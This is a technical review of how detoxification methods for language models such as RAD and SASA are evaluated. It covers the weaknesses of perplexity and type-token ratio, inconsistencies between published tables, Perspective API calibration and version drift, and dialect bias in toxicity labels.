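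The study didn't include RAD or SASA, and its fluency correlations come from adding a concept rather than removing toxicity. A method that pushes a model towards carrots can fail by repeating the word "carrot". Detoxification pushes the model away from certain words and gives it no single word to repeat, so such loops may be rarer.

Perplexity can also correlate strongly with quality within a single method even if the correlation across different models and methods is zero. In the CausalDetox tests, for example, fluency ratings fell as stronger steering raised perplexity. Perplexity is probably more reliable for comparing two values of β in RAD than for comparing RAD with SASA, because two methods can damage text in different ways.

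The type-token ratio can't simply replace perplexity. A random list of different words has a ratio of 1, the maximum, so the measure would miss the strange word choices that a high β can cause. Macocco and colleagues themselves doubt that it would detect damage subtler than repetition.

### Repetition and human writing

Holtzman and colleagues documented the problem with repetition in 2019. They used GPT-2 Large to generate 5,000 texts of up to 200 tokens with each of several sampling methods, and measured perplexity with the same model. The last column gives the share of texts that ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

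| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Most likely token every time | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |
| Full vocabulary | 22.73 | 0.22% |

The worst text has the lowest perplexity. Human writing has moderate perplexity, perhaps because people avoid stating the obvious. Holtzman and colleagues concluded that a good sampling method should produce text that is roughly as predictable as human writing, rather than as predictable as possible.

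Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) found in *Mirostat* that the logarithm of perplexity varies nearly linearly with repetition. As a text grew longer, small values of k or p led to falling perplexity and repetition, while large values led to rising perplexity and incoherence. The 20-token continuations in the RAD and SASA tests are too short to show much of either trend.

If unsteered text is already more predictable than human writing, a moderate rise in perplexity may be harmless or even an improvement. The RAD and SASA papers don't give the perplexity of human continuations, so it isn't clear how far perplexity could rise before it passed the human level. Holtzman and colleagues report 12.38 for human text, but that figure isn't comparable because they used different prompts, longer texts and a different scoring model.

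### Errors that disappear in the average

A serious error can also have little effect on perplexity because the measure averages over tokens. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, prove an extreme case for models that must copy a string of zeros and ones. If a model of a common type can confidently copy arbitrarily long stretches of some sequence, it also copies some other long strings wrongly, yet its perplexity on the correct copies of those strings is almost as low as on the sequence it copies correctly.

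The proof changes one digit in a long string. This barely affects the model's predictions, so the model writes the original digit and gets the copy wrong. The correct digit has high surprise, but perplexity depends on the average surprise over the whole string. An error that adds 10 nats of surprise multiplies perplexity by 1.65 in a text of 20 tokens, but by only 1.01 in a text of 1,000.

Perplexity also combines accuracy with confidence. Suppose one model answers 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions correctly and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8. Its perplexity is 1.44. A second model answers 92 per cent correctly but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.99. Its perplexity is slightly worse, at 1.46, because each confident mistake raises it so much.

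Veličković and colleagues observed this in a model trained to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. On strings similar in length to those in training, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy (the correlation between the logarithm of perplexity and accuracy was −0.94). On much longer strings, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version of the model had one of the highest perplexities.

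These results concern models that predict a known correct answer, whereas a continuation of a web comment has no correct version. The point about averaging still applies, because one absurd word noticeably raises the perplexity of a 20-token continuation but would barely change that of a chatbot's reply of several hundred tokens.

### Faults in the published continuations

The SASA paper includes nine continuations that Llama-2-7B generated from challenging prompts at β = 50. Most are grammatical and free of swear words, but several have faults that perplexity is poorly suited to detect.

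Two of the nine repeat a sentence pattern, and both have a type-token ratio of about 0.64. One reads "It's not even funny anymore. It's not even cute anymore", and the other uses "It's not going to" twice in a row. In a separate set of examples at β = 500, SASA opens its answer to an unrelated prompt with "It's not even funny". Such stock phrases may be common, but Dist-n wouldn't detect this either, because it compares only continuations of the same prompt.

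Other continuations change the subject. One prompt quotes an insult addressed to a woman, and SASA continues it with a remark about living with an eating disorder. In another, the writer complains angrily about repeatedly receiving links to a website. SASA's continuation ends in what seems like a different person's voice, conceding the point and offering to take something down.

SASA can also avoid continuing a hostile sentence by ending it. When a prompt stops in the middle of a rude quotation, SASA closes the quotation marks and moves on to a general reflection about cynicism. This need not raise perplexity much, because a closing quotation mark is often a likely token. It isn't always a fault, since dropping the subject can be the best response to abuse. Whether the result is acceptable depends on what the user wanted, and the scoring model has no information about that.

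RAD's four continuations in the same paper are also mixed in quality. For the complaint about the website, RAD stays on the subject, and the writer grumbles about seeing the site's logo. For a prompt about a family's opinion of one's career, RAD copies almost the entire prompt, while SASA produces a sensible sentence about living in the shadow of other people's expectations. The copied text is easy to predict because the same words are in the prompt given to the scoring model. Its type-token ratio is 0.88, so that measure wouldn't reveal the copying either, and only a comparison with the prompt would.

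Steering doesn't cause all of these faults. Unsteered Llama-2-7B also begins to repeat the prompt about the family. On the football chant prompt, SASA at β = 10 repeats the obscenity until the text ends, but at β = 500 it moves on to the supporters taking to the streets of Doha. Stronger steering improved this text and probably made it less predictable.

The researchers chose these examples, so they can't show how common each fault is.

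### Human ratings of earlier methods

Two earlier papers asked people to compare detoxified texts. Liu and colleagues used 120 non-toxic prompts and 240 pairs of continuations for each comparison, and three raters judged each pair. The raters found DExperts as fluent as unsteered GPT-2 Large, although DExperts' perplexity was 27 per cent higher. If about half the pairs were ties, a test of this size could miss a difference of up to about nine percentage points.

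Lu and colleagues compared Quark, which has a perplexity of 12.47, with six alternatives. The table gives the share of pairs in which raters found one text more fluent. The rest were presumably ties.

| Alternative | Listed perplexity | Quark more fluent | Alternative more fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 11.31 | 26% | 19% |
| PPO | 14.27 | 28% | 18% |
| DAPT | 31.21 | 23% | 18% |
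| DExperts | 32.41 | 26% | 21% |
| PPLM | 32.58 | 27% | 17% |
| GeDi | 60.03 | 29% | 15% |

GeDi has the highest perplexity and also did worst with the raters. Otherwise the two measures disagree. Raters preferred Quark to the unsteered model, even though the unsteered model has a lower perplexity. Quark beat PPO by 10 points and DExperts by only five, although DExperts's listed perplexity is more than twice PPO's. Differences of a few points could be due to chance, but the measures also disagree partly because the perplexities in the table come from two different scales.

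### Why figures from different papers don't match

Liu and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and Ko and colleagues describe the same test of unsteered GPT-2 Large, with the same sampling method and scorer, but report perplexities of 25.45, 11.31 and 6.62 respectively. The difference must come from details that the descriptions leave out.

Lu and colleagues took their results for the older methods from Liu and colleagues. Both papers give GPT-2 Large the same toxicity and diversity scores, but its perplexity changed from 25.45 to 11.31, which Lu and colleagues don't explain. They kept the old perplexities for PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and DAPT and reported new ones for PPO and Quark. Deng and Raffel copied this column into the RAD paper, so their table compares four methods on the old scale with a base model on the new one.

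The same thing happened in the sentiment tests, where the unsteered model's perplexity went from 29.28 to 11.42 while most other entries stayed the same. The perplexity of DExperts when steering towards positive text also changed, from 45.83 in its own paper to 25.83 in the Quark and RAD papers. Only the first digit differs, so this is probably a copying error, and it makes DExperts look much more fluent than it was.

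Differences in how extreme values are treated could explain a gap as large as the one between 25.45 and 11.31. Some continuations end after one or two tokens, and a single very unlikely token can then give a perplexity in the thousands. Suppose 99 continuations have a perplexity of 10 and one has 1,500. Their mean perplexity is 24.9. Leaving out the extreme value gives 10.0, and averaging the log perplexities before exponentiating gives 10.5. Liu and colleagues used the mean perplexity of the continuations, but none of the papers' descriptions of the metric covers the treatment of extreme values, so this explanation is a guess.

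Perplexity also depends on the sampling temperature. In tests by Saglam and Kalogerias, unsteered GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of 4.13 at a temperature of 0.1 and 7.66 at a temperature of 1. The model was the same in both cases, but it chose more predictable words at the lower temperature.

The SASA paper's main table contains all three scales, and its only figure for an unsteered model is 6.62. The next table shows how much this matters for five methods that reach an average maximum toxicity of about 0.2.

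| Method | Toxicity | Listed perplexity | Increase over 6.62 | Increase over the unsteered model on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD, β = 50 | 0.211 | 6.94 | 5% | 5% |
| SASA, β = 50 | 0.191 | 10.16 | 53% | 53% |
| Quark | 0.196 | 12.47 | 88% | 10% |
| PPO | 0.218 | 14.27 | 116% | 26% |
| DExperts | 0.201 | 32.41 | 390% | 27% |

SASA appears to have the second-smallest increase in perplexity when every method is compared with a baseline of 6.62, but it has the largest when each method is compared with its own baseline. The corrected comparison is still rough because a few extreme texts could have inflated the mean perplexity in one experiment, including its baseline, which would make the percentage increase look smaller.

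### Generated text and existing text

In the RAD and SASA papers, perplexity measures how well a fixed scoring model predicts the text each method generates. Some papers use the same name for a different quantity, perplexity on held-out text, which measures how well each model predicts a fixed text, usually human writing that it didn't see in training.

A model that always produces the same bland sentence would do well on the first measure and very badly on the second, held-out perplexity, which therefore penalises a method for ruling out things that people write. Held-out perplexity also depends on how much earlier text the model can use for each prediction. In an example from Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, changing this gives the same model a perplexity of 19.44 or 16.44 on the same text.

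*Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues) compared detoxification methods on a 1.3-billion-parameter model using held-out perplexity, and also measured the model's average accuracy on nine tasks, such as question answering.

| Method | Held-out perplexity | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 10.18 | 54.3% |
| DAPT | 10.40 | 54.7% |
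| DExperts | 19.87 | 46.2% |
| Word banning | Infinite | 54.3% |

DExperts nearly doubled held-out perplexity and lowered the model's task accuracy by eight points, a loss that wouldn't show up in short continuations of web text. Word banning has infinite perplexity because the held-out text contains some of the banned words, which the model gives zero probability. But word banning didn't change task accuracy, so the infinite value greatly overstates the damage.

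RAD and SASA would have the same problem, because truncation gives every token outside the candidate set a probability of zero. To get a finite value, researchers would have to apply the steering to the full vocabulary, which is slow and differs from how people use the methods. Task accuracy is easier to measure, but neither paper reports it.

### What a fair test would report

A fair test would run RAD, SASA and the unsteered model with the same prompts, temperature and truncation, and score all the outputs with the same code. The results would include the median perplexity as well as the mean, with an explanation of how extreme values were handled. Scoring the outputs again with a model from another family would show whether the ranking depends on the scoring model.

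The test should also include the perplexity of human text. RealToxicityPrompts contains the original ending of every prompt, so researchers could easily score the non-toxic endings. If a method's output is much more predictable than those endings, it is probably too bland, and if it is much less predictable, it probably contains too many odd words.

Measuring repetition requires several counts because text can repeat in different places. The type-token ratio measures repetition within a continuation, and Dist-n, which the RAD paper reports, measures it among the 25 continuations of one prompt. Counting shared phrases would measure repetition between a continuation and its prompt, and across continuations of different prompts.

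Researchers can detect changes of subject by measuring the similarity between the sentence embeddings of the prompt and the continuation. In the study by Macocco and colleagues, this similarity correlated at 0.83 with the judge's ratings of how well a text followed its instruction. But a copy of the prompt would score very well, so the measure is useful only alongside a count of copied phrases.

Human raters should compare RAD and SASA directly at settings where their outputs are equally toxic, without knowing which method wrote which text. They should rate fluency and relevance to the prompt separately. If they preferred one method in 26 per cent of pairs and the other in 19 per cent, as in the comparison of Quark with unsteered GPT-2 Large, it would take about 360 independent pairs for the gap to exceed two standard errors. A language model could rate many more texts if researchers first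 checked its ratings against human ratings of detoxified text.

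## How far can the toxicity scores be trusted?

The toxicity scores can probably be trusted to show that RAD and SASA make text much less toxic, because human raters found the same for similar methods. This evidence is indirect, since neither Deng and Raffel nor Ko and colleagues asked people to rate the toxicity of their texts. The scores are unreliable for small differences, and scores from different years aren't comparable.

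### What a score means

A Perspective score measures how certain the classifier is that a text is toxic, not how offensive the text is. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) points out that a text scoring 0.7 isn't necessarily worse than one scoring 0.5. When RAD's β rises from 200 to 300 with GPT-2 Large, average maximum toxicity falls from 0.114 to 0.099. At 200, the classifier already rates most of the texts as very likely harmless, and at 300 it is only slightly more certain.

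Researchers disagree about whether the scores are true probabilities. Welbl and colleagues and Saglam and Kalogerias describe them as calibrated. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, call them uncalibrated, because Jigsaw adjusted them to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. Both descriptions can be correct, since a score can be the right probability for that dataset and far too high for one with fewer toxic texts. If s is the score and t is the share of toxic texts in the new dataset, Bayes' rule gives

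odds that the text is toxic = s/(1 − s) × t/(1 − t)

| Score | Half of texts toxic | 10% toxic | 1% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 21% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 8% |

The calculation assumes that the toxic and harmless texts otherwise resemble the ones Jigsaw used. Perspective was trained on online comments, and generated text may differ from those. Successful steering also lowers t, so a high score becomes weaker evidence of toxicity as a method improves.

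The toxic rate uses a threshold of 0.5, so it counts a text scoring 0.51 as toxic but not one scoring 0.49, although the classifier's uncertainty is almost the same for both. Saglam and Kalogerias cite 88 per cent agreement between this threshold and human raters, but such a figure depends on the mix of toxic and harmless texts. If only 2 per cent were toxic, a classifier that labelled everything harmless would agree with the raters 98 per cent of the time.

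The standard test cuts texts off at 20 tokens, which adds further errors. Welbl and colleagues found that this often leaves too little context to judge a text. The cut-off can also remove the end of a long word and leave a swear word, which raises the score. Automatic scores and human ratings tended to agree better on longer texts.

### How updates change the rankings

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how much Perspective had changed since 2020 by rescoring the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of prompts scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, or by 46 per cent (the paper gives 49). Only 232 prompts rose above 0.5, so the standard set of non-toxic prompts should still be almost entirely non-toxic.

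Updates also changed the order of models. HELM is a public benchmark that adds new language models over time and keeps the scores of the old ones. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored outputs of its 37 models when the benchmark was only about six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which produced 24 changes of rank. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

The scores of detoxification methods changed too. UDDIA, a method published a few months earlier, had an average maximum toxicity of 0.332 in its own paper and 0.236 after rescoring. Even though its score fell, UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods than before, while DAPT looked better. Jigsaw hadn't announced any update that would explain the change.

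The same problem affects the tables in the RAD and SASA papers. Deng and Raffel rescored most of the older methods in mid-2023, and Ko and colleagues copied those scores into a table with their own newer results. The table below shows average maximum toxicity on the non-toxic prompts.

| | Liu and colleagues, 2021 | Deng and Raffel, 2023 | Ko and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.527 | 0.384 | 0.327 |
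| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.376 | 0.376 (copied) |
| DAPT | 0.428 | 0.270 | 0.270 (copied) |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.242 | 0.242 (copied) |
| DExperts | 0.314 | 0.201 | 0.201 (copied) |

PPLM appears to make GPT-2 Large more toxic in the last column, although it makes the model slightly less toxic in the other two. Ko and colleagues warn that the older results may come from other versions of Perspective.

Between 2021 and 2023 the scores fell by 27 to 37 per cent, depending on the method. The figures for Quark and PPO are still from 2022. If Quark's 0.196 had fallen by a similar proportion, it would be between about 0.12 and 0.14, at a perplexity of 12.47. RAD with k = 20 reaches that level at a perplexity of about 14 to 15, so it would be clearly worse than Quark instead of matching it. PPO would be roughly level with RAD. This is an estimate, and Quark's score might have fallen less, because Quark was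 optimised for the older version of the classifier.

The comparison between RAD and SASA is more reliable because Ko and colleagues ran both methods themselves. Saglam and Kalogerias also reran and rescored every method they tested.

### The end of Perspective

Nobody will be able to repeat these measurements after 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February 2026 and offers no help with moving to another tool. After the shutdown, developers who want to compare a new detoxification method with RAD and SASA will have to run all three and score them with something else.

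Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use them to check how closely a replacement matches Perspective, but not to score new continuations. The main replacements all have drawbacks:

- Detoxify is the most widely used open classifier. It runs on the researcher's own computer, so its version can stay fixed. It learned from Jigsaw's data, however, and its documentation warns that it gives high scores to profanity whatever the author's intent.
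- OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts harmful text into 13 categories. OpenAI can change the model behind it, as Jigsaw could with Perspective.
- Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are open language models that take a definition of harmful content as part of their input. Two teams can therefore use the same model and measure different things.

Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated open classifiers alongside them. They also ask researchers who use language models as judges to publish the instructions and settings.

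### Steering and scoring with related labels

RAD's reward model and SASA's boundary were both trained on comments that Jigsaw, the maker of Perspective, released for a public competition. The comments came from a platform called Civil Comments, according to Jigsaw's *Research* page. Perspective's full training data aren't public, but Hartmann and colleagues note that the labels in toxicity datasets usually follow the same annotation scheme as Perspective's.

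Models trained on related labels can make similar mistakes. If RAD's reward model and Perspective both rate harmless sentences about gay people as somewhat toxic, RAD will avoid such sentences and its Perspective score will fall, without any benefit to readers. This overlap between training and evaluation is weaker for RAD and SASA than for Quark, PPO and TIDE, which use Perspective's own scores as their objective. RAD and SASA learned from human labels and use Perspective only for evaluation.

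A second classifier could show how much of the improvement is agreement of this kind, but only if it had a different origin. When Saglam and Kalogerias rescored their texts with Detoxify, RAD came closer to TIDE on three of the four models. But Detoxify was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, including the comments used for RAD and SASA. RAD may therefore have come closer because TIDE had overfitted to Perspective, or because Detoxify resembles RAD's reward model. A classifier trained on unrelated labels would help to separate these explanations.

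Shared labels matter less for the comparison between RAD and SASA because both learned from the same comments. They could still give one method an advantage if its signal reproduces the raters' mistakes more closely.

### What human raters found

Welbl and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence from human raters. They reduced the toxicity of a 1.4-billion-parameter model in three ways: removing documents with high Perspective scores from its training data, filtering its output, and applying PPLM. The output filter is the most similar to RAD. It used a separate classifier, also trained on Civil Comments, to rate up to four continuations, and kept the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did.

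On non-toxic prompts, the filter alone lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.47 to 0.25 and the toxic rate from 44 to 5 per cent. All three methods together lowered the toxic rate to 1 per cent. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per setting. Their average ratings mostly fell as the Perspective scores fell, so a signal learned from these comments can reduce the toxicity people perceive.

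As detoxification became stronger, the raters found a smaller share of toxic texts among the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75. After the strongest interventions, most of these high scores were false positives. When Welbl and colleagues trained the model on the most heavily filtered data, 30 per cent of its continuations with scores above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

False alarms become a larger share of the high scores when a method removes toxic text but leaves harmless text alone. Suppose 500 of 10,000 continuations are toxic, and the classifier flags 80 per cent of the toxic ones and 1 per cent of the others. It flags 400 toxic and 95 harmless texts, so 81 per cent of the flagged texts are toxic. If steering then replaces 95 per cent of the toxic texts with harmless ones, the classifier flags 20 toxic and about 100 harmless texts, and only 17 per cent of the flagged texts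 are toxic.

With RAD at β = 300, only 0.1 per cent of the non-toxic prompts lead to a continuation that Perspective scores above 0.5, or roughly one continuation in 25,000, so false alarms can be no more common than that. Either GPT-2 Large rarely writes harmless text that Perspective would flag, or RAD steers away from that text as well. We can't tell which from the scores alone.

A low score doesn't guarantee that a text is harmless either. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective systematically misses hate speech that relies on background knowledge instead of offensive words. A detoxification method could let a model generate such text and still get an excellent score.

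### Dialects and minority groups

Detoxification can also make a model worse at handling some people's language. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) tested DAPT, PPLM, GeDi and an output filter on GPT-2 Medium, with the same Jigsaw comments as training data. For the first three methods, it measured held-out perplexity (how well the detoxified model predicts existing text) on harmless tweets.

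PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in what the paper calls White-aligned English, and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Without detoxification, perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on their equivalents in White-aligned English. At GeDi's strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high.

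Crowdworkers saw a similar pattern in generated text. For 50 prompts in each dialect, they compared the detoxified continuations with the unsteered model's. All methods reduced toxicity, but more than 80 per cent of raters found GeDi's text less relevant to the prompt. Raters preferred GeDi on relevance only half as often for prompts in African-American English as for other prompts.

Xu and colleagues trace the difference to the labels. Raters who don't know a dialect sometimes mistake harmless sentences for abuse. Many toxic comments attack minority groups, so a classifier also learns to associate the groups' names with toxicity.

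Welbl and colleagues found comparable effects when they filtered training data. The original model predicted text about actors and actresses equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about actresses and lost more accuracy on African-American English than on White-aligned English. Perspective's scores for the filtered model's responses to the two dialects were misleading. Perspective gave a toxic rate of 22 per cent for prompts in African-American English and 14 per cent for those in White-aligned English, whereas human raters found similar, very low levels of toxicity.

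Overall perplexity can rise only slightly even when a loss of this kind is large. Suppose a filter lets through only one in ten of a model's texts about women. Welbl and colleagues prove that the cross-entropy loss per token on a text of n tokens then rises by at most ln(10)/n. For a text of 100 tokens, perplexity rises by at most 2.3 per cent, even though such texts may have become ten times rarer.

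Neither team tested RAD or SASA, which didn't exist in 2021, but the cause would apply to both because they learn from the same comments. Mistaken labels may affect SASA more than RAD. SASA counts every comment with a label above 0 as toxic, so one rater's mistake can be enough to class a harmless comment as toxic. Xu and colleagues reduced this risk by discarding comments that between 10 and 50 per cent of raters had called toxic.

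Ko and colleagues' test with actors and actresses compares the toxicity of the continuations, not their perplexity, so it doesn't answer this question. A direct test would run both methods on matched prompts in the two dialects and compare how much perplexity rises in each dialect and how relevant raters judge the continuations to be.

More recent work suggests that Perspective's biases extend beyond English dialects. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that it rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. In an earlier example, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw hasn't published who labelled the data or what texts they saw, so outsiders who measure such differences can't establish their cause.

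### Differences between readers

Even careful raters disagree about what is toxic. In tests by Welbl and colleagues, agreement between raters was 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An average rating may therefore match few individual readers' judgments.

Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, tried to adapt a model to each reader. They used PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100. For each person they calculated a sensitivity to six kinds of toxicity, including insults, profanity and threats:

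sensitivity = Σ dᵢτᵢ / Σ dᵢ, with dᵢ = 1 − ratingᵢ/100

Here τᵢ is the Perspective score of response i for that kind of toxicity, and dᵢ measures how much the person disliked the response.

The formula's sensitivity score depends on which responses a person saw as well as how they react to toxicity. Suppose one person rates a response with toxicity 0.1 at 90 and a response with toxicity 0.6 at 20. Their sensitivity is 0.54. Another person sees only responses with toxicity 0.6 and rates them all at 50. Their sensitivity is 0.6, although nothing suggests that they object to toxic language. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and call the profiles a proxy. Errors in Perspective's toxicity scores also carry over into the profiles.

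The researchers compared seven methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 200 prompts. They measured the distance between the toxicity scores of each generated response and those of the response the user had liked best. Every method reduced this distance overall, by 28 to 47 per cent. The most effective method, which added safety instructions and examples to the prompt, mostly made responses safer for everyone instead of adapting them to the individual. Results varied between groups, and one method increased the distance for mixed-race users. Some groups were small, so these differences are uncertain.

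The study didn't include RAD or SASA, but one of its methods, classifier-guided decoding, works much like RAD. It scores the top k candidates with Detoxify, weights each candidate's six scores by the person's sensitivities and subtracts the total from that candidate's logit. It then picks the candidate with the highest adjusted logit instead of drawing one at random. The distance fell by 34 per cent, and the reductions were more concentrated on the kinds of toxicity that mattered most to each person.

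As published, RAD and SASA each use a single toxicity signal. A user can raise or lower β but can't ask for fewer threats while allowing swear words. That would require a separate reward model or boundary for each kind of toxicity, each with its own β.
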